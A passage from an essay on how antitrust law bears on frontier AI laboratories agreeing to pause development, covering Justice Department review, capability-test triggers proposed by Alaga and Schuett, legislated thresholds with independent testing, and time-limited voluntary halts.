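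The Justice Department's review would be the easiest to arrange. Stanley Woodward, who leads its antitrust division, has offered a meeting to any frontier laboratory with a concern. A company can describe a planned agreement, and the department will say whether it intends to challenge the plan. But private plaintiffs could still sue, and officials who find an agreement harmless to competition have not approved it on the public's behalf.

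Triggers set in advance look most promising for AI. An article in Lawfare describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, and other developers learn of the result and pause work on similar models. They resume once they have dealt with the danger and met defined safety thresholds. If each laboratory decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is small because there is no agreement. The risk grows as the commitments become firmer, but firm commitments are the ones rivals can rely on.

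Legislators could remove that conflict by writing the triggers into law. They could hold hearings beforehand, let a public body set the thresholds, and protect only the pauses those thresholds trigger. Laboratories could then stop within hours under a rule the public had already accepted, and would not need a general licence to make agreements. Someone independent would have to run the tests, because a company could otherwise fail a rival's model or pass its own.

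If a danger was missing from the list because nobody foresaw it, as recombinant DNA would have been in 1970, scientists would still have to stop on their own authority and ask the public afterwards. They could make this easier to accept by announcing, when they stop, a date on which the halt will end unless a public body extends it, and by letting that body set the terms for resuming.
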